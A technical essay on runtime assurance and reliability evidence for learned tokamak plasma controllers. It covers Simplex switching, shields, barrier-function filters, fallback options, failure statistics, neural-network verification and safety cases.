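A plant can be within all its limits even when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. Similarly, a drifting plasma may not have touched the wall but may already be moving too fast for the magnets to stop. The safe set contains only the states from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits from then on. A stronger backup makes this set larger.

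The plant also keeps moving while the monitor detects the problem and the switch takes effect. Tabatabaeipour and Blanke, in *Calculation of Critical Fault Recovery Time for Nonlinear Systems*, state the resulting condition. Let S be the safe set, t_d the detection delay, t_s the switching delay, and φ(t) the plant's state after a time t under the faulty commands. Recovery is possible if

φ(t) stays in S for all t from 0 to t_d + t_s

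A simple way to meet this condition is to make the switch act some distance inside the edge of the safe set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, which sets that distance from the plant's greatest rate of change and the length of a control step. With both delays included, it becomes

margin ≥ greatest rate of change × (t_d + t_s)

A simple model of plasma pressure shows what delay costs. Let x be the normalised pressure, with a limit of 3, and P the heating power in megawatts:

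dx/dt = −x/T + bP

The first term is the heat loss, with T = 0.1 seconds, and the second is the heating, with b = 3 per megawatt per second. At 10 megawatts, the pressure settles exactly at the limit, and at 12 megawatts it would settle at 3.6. If the learned controller wrongly requests 12 megawatts and the backup turns the heating off, the pressure starts falling immediately, so in this model every state up to the limit is recoverable.

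Sha and colleagues proved that three computers checking one another can replace a faulty controller within two of their longest sampling periods after the fault becomes detectable. With a 20-millisecond period, the replacement could take 40 milliseconds, during which the pressure would rise from 2.70 to the limit. The switch must therefore start by the time the pressure reaches 2.70. With a 2-millisecond period, it could wait until 2.97, so the slower monitor reduces the pressure range available to the operators by about 9% of the limit.

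Delay does far more harm when the plasma is unstable. Suppose DIII-D's magnets could correct a vertical drift of up to 2 centimetres, and the drift grows almost threefold every 1.25 milliseconds. With a total delay of 1 millisecond, the switch must act when the drift reaches 9 millimetres. With 5 milliseconds, it must act at 0.4 millimetres, and with 20 milliseconds, at 2 nanometres, which no sensor on the machine could measure. Runtime assurance for vertical position therefore has to run inside the fast magnet loop, as vertical control itself does.

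Switching too early also causes trouble. The F-16's designers had test pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these tests, the designers decided the automatic system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot said a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

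The switch also needs a rule for returning control from the backup to the learned controller. If it returns control as soon as the plant looks safe, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which can destabilise a plant that either would keep stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the backup to stay in control for a minimum time, long enough for the plant to settle.

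### Shields

A shield blocks unsafe actions, using a model of the plant that engineers have divided into a finite number of states. For a plasma, each state could be a narrow range of pressure, density and current. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to compute a shield. An algorithm first lists the states that break a limit. It then adds every state from which a disturbance could push the plant into a listed state, whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. The remaining states are safe, and the shield permits only actions that keep the plant among them.

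This guarantee covers every disturbance in the model, however unlikely, so the shield may block nearly every action. A probabilistic shield instead allows actions whose risk is small enough, but small risks add up. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a 10% limit on the total risk. At each step, the controller can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of failure. A shield that doesn't count past risks can allow the risky action every time, because the controller could always choose harmless actions afterwards. Taking the risky action four times would bring the total risk to 34%.

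A plasma controller makes many more decisions. One that acts every 20 milliseconds makes 15,000 in a 300-second discharge. Even if the shield limits the risk from each decision to one in a million, the risk for the whole discharge can reach 1.5%, which is higher than ITER's assumed disruption rate at full power.

Engineers can also use the shield during training, so the controller learns what it will be allowed to do. This might have prevented the DIII-D disruption in which a minimum beam power limit that was not included in training blocked the learned controller's request. When the shield replaces an action, the training program should credit the reward to the action carried out. Otherwise, the controller learns that its blocked request worked well.

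### Predictive safety filters

Before a predictive filter passes on a command, it simulates one step under that command, followed by the backup controller's response. Hobbs and colleagues require the simulated path to stay within the limits and to end in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe. If the path fails either test, the backup takes over. Because the filter checks each command this way, it does not need a complete map of safe states.

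The backup controller can be as complicated as the learned one if the system checks each backup plan while running. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. If the backup proposes a bad plan, the system follows the last plan that passed. In simulations, neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands but still kept groups of F-16s from colliding.

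*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) also bases its safety argument on the recovery mode. Engineers need an accurate model only of how the plant behaves during recovery, and the main controller can take any action that keeps recovery possible. This would suit a tokamak if physicists understood ramp-downs better than high-performance plasmas.

At ITER, a safety filter would have to simulate a ramp-down of about 60 seconds within each control cycle. Detailed plasma simulations are far too slow for this, so the filter would need a much simpler model, and its errors would grow over the simulated minute. The filter could instead predict only the next few hundred milliseconds, but it would then need a set of plasma states already known to be safe, so that it could check that the prediction ends in one of them.

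### Control barrier functions, with an example

A control barrier function limits how fast the plant may approach a limit. In the pressure model, let h = 3 − x be the remaining margin. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

so the margin may shrink quickly when it is large but must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. If the condition always holds, the margin after a time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

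With α = 20 per second, the condition becomes dx/dt ≤ 20(3 − x). Substituting the pressure model gives the highest permitted power:

P ≤ [x/T + 20(3 − x)] / b = (60 − 10x) / 3

The filter passes on whichever permitted power is closest to the request.

| Pressure x | Highest permitted power | Power applied after a request for 12 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 13.33 MW | 12 MW |
| 2.4 | 12.00 MW | 12 MW |
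| 2.8 | 10.67 MW | 10.67 MW |
| 3.0 | 10.00 MW | 10 MW |

A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With α = 100, the 12-megawatt request would pass unchanged until the pressure reached 2.93.

The proof assumes that the filter updates continuously, but a computer holds each command until its next update. If the computer holds the highest permitted power in this example, the pressure reaches the limit after T·ln 2, or 69 milliseconds, whatever the starting pressure. A 20-millisecond cycle is therefore fast enough, but a 100-millisecond cycle is too slow. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) proposes calculating such time limits in advance, so that the running computer needs only a deadline, not a model of the plant.

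Engineers disagree about whether Simplex or a safety filter controls the plant more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate Simplex with rapid switching and barrier filters with gradual corrections. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists rapid switching as a weakness of safety filters and favors Simplex where computing power is scarce. A laboratory would have to test both with its own actuators and delays.

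### When the model is wrong

The barrier's guarantee is only as good as the value of T. Suppose the plasma holds its heat better than expected, so that T is really 0.125 seconds. At the limit, the filter still permits 10 megawatts, and

dx/dt = −3/0.125 + 3 × 10 = 6 per second

The pressure passes the limit even though the filter works as designed. As the pressure rises further, the formula permits less and less power, so the pressure settles at 3.33, about 11% above the limit. That might be tolerable for a limit with some safety margin, but it could cause a disruption if an instability starts at 3.

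The usual remedy is a robust margin, which makes the condition hold for every plausible value of T. If T could be as high as 0.125, the permitted power falls to (60 − 12x)/3, or 8.8 megawatts at a pressure of 2.8 and 8 megawatts at the limit. If T is actually 0.1, the pressure cannot settle above 2.73. Fusion power rises roughly with the square of the pressure, so the margin then reduces output by about 17%. The margin also protects only against errors that engineers anticipated. If T is 0.15, the pressure settles at 3.21, which is above the limit.

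A safety margin can also change during operation. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) study control under conditions that change in unknown ways and recalibrate the margin as data arrive. This avoids keeping a worst-case margin at all times, but the margin, like an adaptive alarm threshold, adjusts only after a change has begun to affect the plant.

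No margin helps if the actuators are too weak. In the example, turning off the heating always lowers the pressure, but in a burning plasma, most of the heat comes from the fusion reactions. At 500 megawatts of fusion power, the reactions heat ITER's plasma with about 100 megawatts, so turning off 36 megawatts of external heating removes only about a quarter of the total heating. If the pressure would still rise with the external heating off, no heating command satisfies the barrier condition. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot exist where no action is safe, and that the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirement.

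### Keeping density and energy within fixed bounds

Berger (2026), in *Burn and Density Control in Uncertain Tokamak Models with Prescribed Error Bounds*, avoids relying on an exact value for the confinement time, which ITER cannot measure in real time. The formulas that predict it are uncertain by 15–20%. Berger's funnel controller keeps the plasma's stored energy and density within a chosen distance of their targets by reacting more strongly as the error grows. In the simplest kind of funnel controller, the correction is the error e multiplied by

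k = 1 / (1 − (e/ψ)²)

where ψ is the largest permitted error. The multiplier is 1.3 when the error is half the permitted size, 5.3 at 90% and 50 at 99%.

The controller needs some facts about the structure of the plant's equations, but not the equations themselves. For example, heating changes the stored energy directly, while fuel enters as neutral gas and raises the density only after it ionises. The design therefore treats the two actuators differently. It also allows for uncertain confinement, gas from the walls and bursts of energy from the plasma's edge.

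Berger's design is weakest when an actuator reaches its limit. Heating cannot be negative or exceed the installed power, so the controller sometimes cannot apply the correction it has calculated. The design then shifts the target, and the proof bounds the error around the shifted target. The proof also assumes these shifts stay below limits chosen beforehand. In the ITER scenario, the target density is 85% of the level where disruptions become likely. If the permitted error and the shift were each 10% of the target, the density could reach 102% of that level without violating the guarantee.

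Berger suggests that a funnel controller could take over from a learned controller whenever the plasma nears the edge of the permitted range. The funnel controller would be a good backup for controlling energy and density, but the plasma model contains only averages over the whole plasma. It does not represent tearing modes or vertical position, so a plasma could disrupt even when its average energy and density are on target. Berger demonstrates the controller on a simulated ITER plasma. A tokamak test would also have to include measurement noise and the other control loops.

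### A statistical margin for planned commands

*From Uncertain to Safe* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety margin into the learned controller itself. The controller is a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step, here into a complete plan of commands and a prediction of the plant's response. The method compares earlier predictions with recorded outcomes to find how large the model's errors usually are. It then steers the plan so the predicted safety score stays within its limit even after an error of that size is added. With a limit of 3 and an error bound of 0.2, for example, the predicted score would have to stay below 2.8.

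In three simulated tasks, including control of a tokamak plasma, this was the only method tested that met every safety constraint. The statistical guarantee is weaker than that result suggests, because a bound with 95% confidence would allow 29 violations in 580 independent discharges. The new plans also differ from the recorded ones, so the bound holds only if the method weights the past errors correctly. The recorded cases used to calculate the margin also influence the later tuning, so they are less independent of the final model than conformal prediction normally requires.

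This method also has no separate monitor or backup. It could make a learned controller less likely to need correction, but something outside the model would still have to stop a bad plan.

### Ramp-downs prepared in advance

Another option is to prepare fixed schedules for ending a discharge. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (Wang, So et al., 2024) used reinforcement learning to produce a library of ramp-downs for SPARC, a tokamak under construction in Massachusetts. Staff could test each schedule in a more detailed simulator before loading it into the machine. The same approach later produced the ramp-downs tested on TCV.

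SPARC's main scenario has a plasma current of 8.7 million amperes, and the ramp-down has to bring it below 2 million, a level at which existing tokamaks have operated safely. The controller could lower the current by 0.5 to 3 million amperes per second, so a ramp-down would take about 2 to 13 seconds. Wang and colleagues built their training simulator from 336 ramp-downs calculated with an established plasma code.

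Users can set limits on eight quantities, including density, pressure and the rate of energy loss, and get new schedules within seconds without retraining. This is useful because nobody knows SPARC's exact limits before it runs. Under strict limits, some schedules slightly exceeded one limit on the current distribution near the end. Staying within the limit on energy loss was also difficult, even when training penalised violations more heavily. Wang and colleagues suspect that no schedule could always meet it, because the plasma loses heat rapidly when it leaves its high-confinement state. Checking schedules before the machine needs them can reveal such conflicts.

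A library of schedules could supply the backup in a Simplex system, but each schedule works only for plasmas close enough to the ones it assumes, as the TCV ramp-down with the wrong inner gap showed. Staff would need to determine a safe set for each schedule, and the monitor would have to keep the plasma inside at least one of these sets.

### Giving an adaptive controller time to recover

A controller that adapts to faults may perform badly for a moment before it recovers. If the monitor takes over at the first large error and keeps control, it can prevent a recovery that would have succeeded. A recovery deadline gives the controller a limited time to correct itself.

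Engineers can use conformal prediction to set the deadline. For example, they could record how long the controller takes to recover in 199 simulated faults and use the 190th-shortest time as the deadline. If the next fault is exchangeable with those 199, the controller has at least a 95% chance of recovering before the deadline. The monitor then interrupts no more than 5% of recoveries that would have succeeded.

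This deadline limits unnecessary takeovers, but waiting is safe only if the deadline plus the switching delay is shorter than the time the plasma takes to leave the backup's safe set. If the 190th-shortest recovery takes 80 milliseconds but the plasma can leave the safe set in 60 milliseconds, no deadline meets both requirements. The backup should then take over early, even though some takeovers will be unnecessary.

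Retraining can change how long recovery takes, so staff have to recalculate the deadline for each new version. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) argues more broadly that a change to the controller, monitor or backup calls for checking detection errors, delays and the ability to recover together.

### Where can a tokamak fall back to?

Runtime assurance works best when the plant has a safe state it can move to. A car can stop, an aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. A tokamak at full current has no such state, because the plasma needs constant active control. The only harmless state is one with little or no current, and the plasma can disrupt before reaching it.

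The three main fallbacks differ in speed and cost. The times below are for ITER.

| Fallback | Time needed | Main way it can fail | Cost if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller continues the discharge | A few control cycles to take over | The plasma is outside the range it can control, or a sensor or actuator has failed | Some performance |
| Ramp-down | About 60 seconds | An instability develops on the way down | The rest of the discharge |
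| Mitigation | About 30 milliseconds | The alarm comes too late or the injector fails | The discharge, and stress on the machine |

A conventional controller is the best fallback when only the learned controller has failed. It should run all the time, with its output disconnected, so that its estimates are current when it takes over. However, a learned controller can create plasmas that the conventional one cannot hold. The learned controller on TCV, for example, kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, and a backup designed for one plasma might not be able to take over. To keep this fallback, the monitor must confine the learned controller to plasmas the conventional one can handle, which removes some of the benefit of learning. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller can meet the requirements.

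A ramp-down also needs a working controller, because the magnets must hold the plasma in position throughout. A ramp-down is a reasonable response to a loss of heating or a slow build-up of impurities, but if magnetic control fails, mitigation may be the only option left.

The choice between a ramp-down and immediate mitigation depends on how well mitigation would work later. Let S be the cost of a successful mitigation, M the cost of an unmitigated disruption and c the cost of attempting a ramp-down. Let f be the chance that the ramp-down ends in a disruption, and r the chance that the mitigation system catches it. If immediate mitigation always succeeds, the ramp-down is cheaper on average when

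c + f·[r·S + (1 − r)·M] < S

Suppose M is 100 times S and c is a tenth of S. If the mitigation system would catch 95% of disruptions during the ramp-down, trying a ramp-down first is worthwhile only if fewer than 15% of ramp-downs disrupt. If the system would catch 99%, that limit rises to about 45%. A more reliable mitigation system therefore lets operators try the gentler response first in more situations.

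False alarms from the monitor can also cause disruptions. If it wrongly orders a ramp-down in 1% of healthy discharges, and 10% of these ramp-downs disrupt, it adds about ten disruptions in 10,000 discharges. If mitigation fails in 5% of those, the monitor adds an average of about 0.5 unmitigated disruptions, half of what ITER can tolerate at full current. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system had this kind of danger in mind when they ranked its requirements, putting doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third.

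A tokamak's monitor should therefore choose the mildest fallback that can still succeed, and keep checking whether stronger ones are still available. With 200 milliseconds left, it could try the conventional controller for 100 milliseconds and still have time to inject the pellets.

### Failures that defeat both the controller and the monitor

The Simplex guarantee covers errors in the learned controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the switching logic work correctly. Both depend on measurements, computers and actuators that the learned controller may also use.

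Suppose the pressure sensor in the barrier example sticks at 2.5. The filter permits 11.67 megawatts at that reading, and keeps permitting it as the real pressure climbs to 3.5. The learned controller receives the same reading, so the rise in pressure does not lead it to request less power. Neither program has a fault, and a larger safety margin would only partly compensate for the sensor error.

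A similar problem arises if the learned controller and the predictive filter use the same simulator, because a plan that exploits one of the simulator's errors will also pass the filter's check. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate system to decide which commands may be carried out. A separate program is not enough if it relies on the same training data, because it may have learned the same error.

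Even a small overlap between the causes of controller and monitor failures can dominate the overall failure rate. Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous error in one discharge out of 100, and the monitor misses one such error in 100. If the failures are independent, one discharge in 10,000 has a dangerous error that goes undetected. If 5% of the controller's errors come from a sensor fault that also prevents the monitor from detecting them, the figure rises to about six in 10,000. Perfect monitor software would reduce it only to five in 10,000.

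The F-16 system does not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a wrong position estimate could make it fly the aircraft into the ground. That rule makes sense when a conscious pilot is on board to take over. Nobody can take over control of a plasma within milliseconds, so a tokamak's monitor needs a backup source of information in case its main one fails.

That source should preferably be a different kind of sensor. For example, the learned controller could use the stored energy measured by a magnetic loop, while the monitor calculates pressure from temperature and density. The filter can then use the higher of the two values. This keeps the pressure within its limit as long as at least one value is not too low, although a faulty high reading would reduce the heating unnecessarily.

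## What evidence can show that a learned system is reliable before it is used?

Before a laboratory lets a learned system protect or run a tokamak, staff can test the system, prove mathematical statements about it and review how its developers built it. They then have to decide how much confidence that evidence justifies.

### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose a predictor misses a share p of disruptions and its errors are independent. The chance that it catches n disruptions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, staff can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most p if a predictor with that miss rate would manage the same run no more than 5% of the time:

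(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

| Highest miss rate claimed | Disruptions to catch without a miss | Discharges needed if 1% disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |

At one discharge every half hour, 29,900 discharges would take about 15,000 hours. ITER's first deuterium-tritium phase would produce about six disruptions at full power. If the predictor caught all six, staff could conclude only that its miss rate at full power is below 39%.

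A predictor that misses 0.5% of disruptions satisfies the 1% claim, but it has only a 22% chance of passing this test by catching 299 in a row. Staff could instead plan a test of 473 disruptions that allows one miss. If they retrain the predictor after a miss, they have a new model and must start counting again.

A controller acts continuously, so the relevant measure of its reliability is its failure rate per hour. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once per 18-month run on average, a plant would need three such runs without a failure, which would take four and a half years.

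### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours, so testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

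Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six bug removals. Even if that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight computer's target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, leaving those that testers rarely see. They also warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Retraining a neural network carries the same risk because it can change the output for every input.

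Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from failure-free running. After a time t₀ without a failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for time t without a failure, its estimated chance of running for a further time T without one is t/(t + T), so its odds of lasting as long again are even. A controller that has run for 1,000 five-second discharges without a failure has 83 minutes of failure-free operation. By this formula, its chance of completing an 18-month run without a failure is about one in 9,400.

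The argument is sometimes taken further than Littlewood and Strigini intended. In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. A 1% miss rate is a modest requirement by aviation standards, and staff on a small tokamak that disrupts every day could test it within a few campaigns. ITER cannot tolerate the disruptions that the test needs.

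### Getting more out of fewer trials

Accelerated testing helps when a system has to act only rarely. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time as

R·K·t / P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour, t the length of the mission and P the permitted failure probability. With a tenth of a second per test, their one-in-a-billion target takes 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives a single input a month. They set the second case aside because real-time systems seldom work so slowly.

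A disruption predictor belongs partly in that second case. It computes a risk many times a second, but it has to catch a disruption in perhaps one of every 100 discharges. A computer can replay 2,995 five-second discharges at their original speed in about four hours, so testing is limited by the number of independent disruptions on record. Replaying the same 300 recordings ten times adds no new ones.

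Simulated disruptions could fill the gap, but only if engineers trust the simulator. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts now concern the test equipment and the "oracle", which checks whether each answer is right. For a tokamak, the test equipment includes a plasma simulator, and the oracle has to determine whether a plasma would have disrupted.

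**Rare-event simulation** reduces the number of simulated runs. Suppose a controller fails only when a random disturbance, normally distributed, exceeds four standard deviations. This happens about once in 32,000 runs, so estimating the probability to within about 10% by plain sampling takes some 3.2 million runs. In importance sampling, engineers draw the disturbance from a different distribution, centred on four standard deviations, so that about half the runs fail. They then multiply each failure by a weight:

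weight = (probability of this disturbance in reality) / (probability of it in the test)

The weighted average estimates the true failure probability, and about 450 runs now give the same precision. Another technique, splitting, breaks a rare failure into steps. If a disturbed plasma must pass through five successively worse states, and has a 10% chance of reaching each one from the one before, its chance of reaching the last is one in 100,000. Engineers can estimate the probability of each step separately by restarting simulations from the previous state.

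Both techniques estimate the failure probability of the simulated plant. If the real disturbances are spread 10% more widely than the engineers assumed, the controller in the example fails once in about 7,200 runs, more than four times as often as estimated. Few recorded discharges contain such extreme disturbances, so engineers can hardly use the data to correct the assumption.

### What prior evidence is worth

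Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how well its development method has worked before. If a method has produced n good systems in n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that the next one will be good as (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no earlier opinion. Ten successful retrainings of a predictor would therefore give about a 92% chance that the eleventh will be good. That is useful, but far from enough to replace a test of the new model. The calculation also assumes that all the retrainings are alike, whereas in Koshizuka and Yaguchi's tests, changing only the random seed ruined a predictor's alarms.

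Strong prior beliefs also make the test less important. An engineer who tests a system for only a thousand hours and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million must have been nearly convinced of this before the test began.

Doubt about a claim can matter more than the number in it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, treat an expert's confidence as part of the calculation. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a predictor misses at most 0.1% of disruptions. If the expert is wrong, the predictor might in the worst case miss all of them. The chance of missing the next disruption is then at most

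0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%

Almost all of that total comes from the 1% doubt. Better evidence about the existing predictor could therefore reduce the total a great deal, while a predictor ten times better would barely change it.

The remaining way to make the task easier is to require less reliability from the learned part. Littlewood and Strigini cite work by Littlewood and Rushby on pairing a complex system with one so simple that it may be free of faults. The chance that both fail on the same demand is then at most the product of the complex system's probability of failure on demand and the probability that the simple one contains any fault. If a learned controller requests too much power in one discharge out of 100, and engineers estimate a one-in-1,000 chance that the power limiter has a fault, the chance that both fail in the same discharge is at most one in 100,000. Engineers have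 to justify the assumption that the two probabilities are independent, and a shared sensor can make it false.

This works for a power limiter, because engineers can write down exactly what it should do, but not for a backup alarm based on locked modes, which misses some disruptions even if its code has no faults.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification of a neural network proves that its output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated region, including inputs that no one has tested. The simplest method calculates lower and upper bounds on the values in each layer, from input to output.

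Take a toy disruption predictor with two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the locked-mode amplitude x₁ and the radiated power x₂. It has two hidden neurons and a risk score y:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The predictor raises an alarm when y is at least 0.45. Engineers want to prove that it raises an alarm whenever x₁ is between 0.8 and 1.0 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

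| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2(0.8) + 0.4 − 1 = 1.0 | 2(1.0) + 0.6 − 1 = 1.6 |
| h₂ | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| y | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 |

The lower bound of 0.4 is below the threshold, so the proof fails, even though the network's true minimum is 0.6, which meets the threshold. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.8, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.0, and x₁ cannot have both values at once. If engineers split the region at x₁ = 0.9 and repeat the calculation, the lower bounds for the two parts are 0.5 and 0.6, which proves the claim.

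Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each neuron of this type is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns to check, although good tools rule out most of them in groups. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced a tool called Reluplex and used it on networks of that size, with five inputs each, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Later tools can handle image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, but typically only for very small changes to one image at a time.

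Power grids provide an example closer to fusion. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke et al., 2020) calculated the worst violation of grid limits that neural networks choosing generator output could cause anywhere in their input region. The proven worst case was up to ten times as large as the worst violation found by ordinary sampling. The worst cases lay at the edges of the training region, and training on a wider region than the one in use reduced these violations.

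Deciding what to prove about a disruption predictor is hard because nobody has a formula for "about to disrupt". No tool can therefore prove that a network will detect every disruption. Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that a 5% error in any sensor cannot cancel a strong alarm, or that a higher locked-mode amplitude never lowers the risk score. Even these proofs may fail because of input combinations that no plasma could produce. A predictor that reads 12 signals at 100 moments has 1,200 inputs, and a proof that lets each vary freely has to cover many such combinations.

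### Proofs about the controller and plasma together

A controller's output affects its next input, so engineers need to know which states the plant can reach over many control cycles. **Reachability analysis** starts with a set of possible plant states, bounds the network's commands over that set, and uses a model of the plant to calculate a set that contains every possible next state. The calculation is then repeated for each later cycle. If none of the resulting sets crosses a limit, the modelled plant cannot cross one during those cycles.

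The pressure model used earlier for safety filters is dx/dt = −x/T + 3P, where x is the pressure, P is the power in megawatts, T is 0.1 seconds, and the pressure limit is 3. Suppose interval bounds show that a network never requests more than 9.5 megawatts while the pressure is at or below 2.85. At that power, the pressure settles at 3 × 0.1 × 9.5 = 2.85. A plasma that starts below 2.85 therefore stays below it for as long as the network runs, so this short calculation covers more operating time than any test could.

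Like the safety filter, the proof depends on T. If the plasma holds its heat only 6% better than the model assumes, the same 9.5 megawatts can push the pressure past 3.

Published closed-loop benchmarks use systems much simpler than a tokamak. A yearly competition for verification tools includes a pendulum, a cruise-control system and a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The magnet controller on the TCV tokamak had far more inputs and outputs than these systems, and the physics of the plasma's shape is much harder to bound reliably than a quadrotor's motion.

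Hsu and Tsukamoto offer a statistical alternative for cases where no trustworthy plant model exists. They record whole runs and find a learned model's largest error in each. Conformal prediction turns those errors into a single margin, which they add to the controller's safety condition. The resulting guarantee holds for a complete run of fixed length with a given probability, such as 99%. They tested the method on four simulated problems. Conformal prediction usually assumes that the recorded runs and future runs are exchangeable, which is doubtful if the new controller takes the plasma to states that the old one avoided.

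### Proofs about the surrounding code

A network with proven bounds can still fail because of the program around it. For example, a clamp may replace a requested power with the maximum if it is above the maximum, and with the minimum if it is below the minimum. A faulty calculation can return the special value "not a number", for which computers treat both comparisons as false, so the invalid request passes through the clamp unchanged. A proof that the clamp always works has to cover this value, which testers may never try.

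Such proofs used to take too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. A small, separate program checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

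The proofs show that 239 test programs built from these libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. They assume a single-threaded program on a modelled processor and operating system. This is a large step, and code for clamps and switches is usually far smaller than these libraries. But a clamp with the wrong maximum can still run without crashing, so a plant also needs proof that the code meets its specification. A control system also needs proof that the code finishes on time.

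Google DeepMind has since shown that AI can help with that stronger kind of proof. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that engineers and AI agents proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification. The agents wrote more than six million lines of proof, and people reviewed the roughly 1% of the codebase that an agent flagged.

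As proofs become less expensive, the specification becomes relatively more important. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may not match reality. If engineers specify the wrong beam limit, a correct proof will show only that the controller obeys that limit.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

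A safety case sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. A usable claim about a disruption predictor might be that, at plasma currents up to 7.5 million amperes, it raises an alarm in at least 95% of disruptions at least 30 milliseconds before the plasma loses its heat, and raises false alarms in at most 1% of healthy discharges. Claiming only that the predictor is reliable would be too vague to test.

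*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process for building such a case alongside the model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and reports that the process has six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence. The table applies the stages to the disruption predictor.

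| AMLAS stage | Evidence for the predictor's claim | A possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Operating range, and the response that an alarm triggers | The range omits ramp-downs |
| 2. Requirements | Deadline, recall and false-alarm limits, and a rule for missing signals | The limits ignore failures of the pellet injectors |
| 3. Data | Reasons why the recorded discharges represent future ones | Few disruptions near the top current |
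| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design choices and the developers' own tests | Developers chose the threshold on test data |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests on at least 59 new disruptions and 299 healthy discharges, and proofs about sensor errors | Several test discharges are near-copies |
| 6. Deployment | Shadow operation with live signals, and a log of wrong outputs | Older protection ends discharges before their outcome is clear |

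This claim is weakest at the third stage, where AMLAS requires data that are relevant to the plant, accurate, balanced and complete. Suppose the team has 200 test disruptions, of which only eight occurred above 6 million amperes, and the predictor catches 196 of the 200, including all eight. Its overall recall is 98%, but eight successes are consistent with a miss rate of up to 31% at high current. More tests at low current would not reduce this uncertainty. The team can either limit the claim to currents below 6 million amperes or give a physical reason why disruptions above and below that level look the same in the predictor's inputs, and then test that reason.

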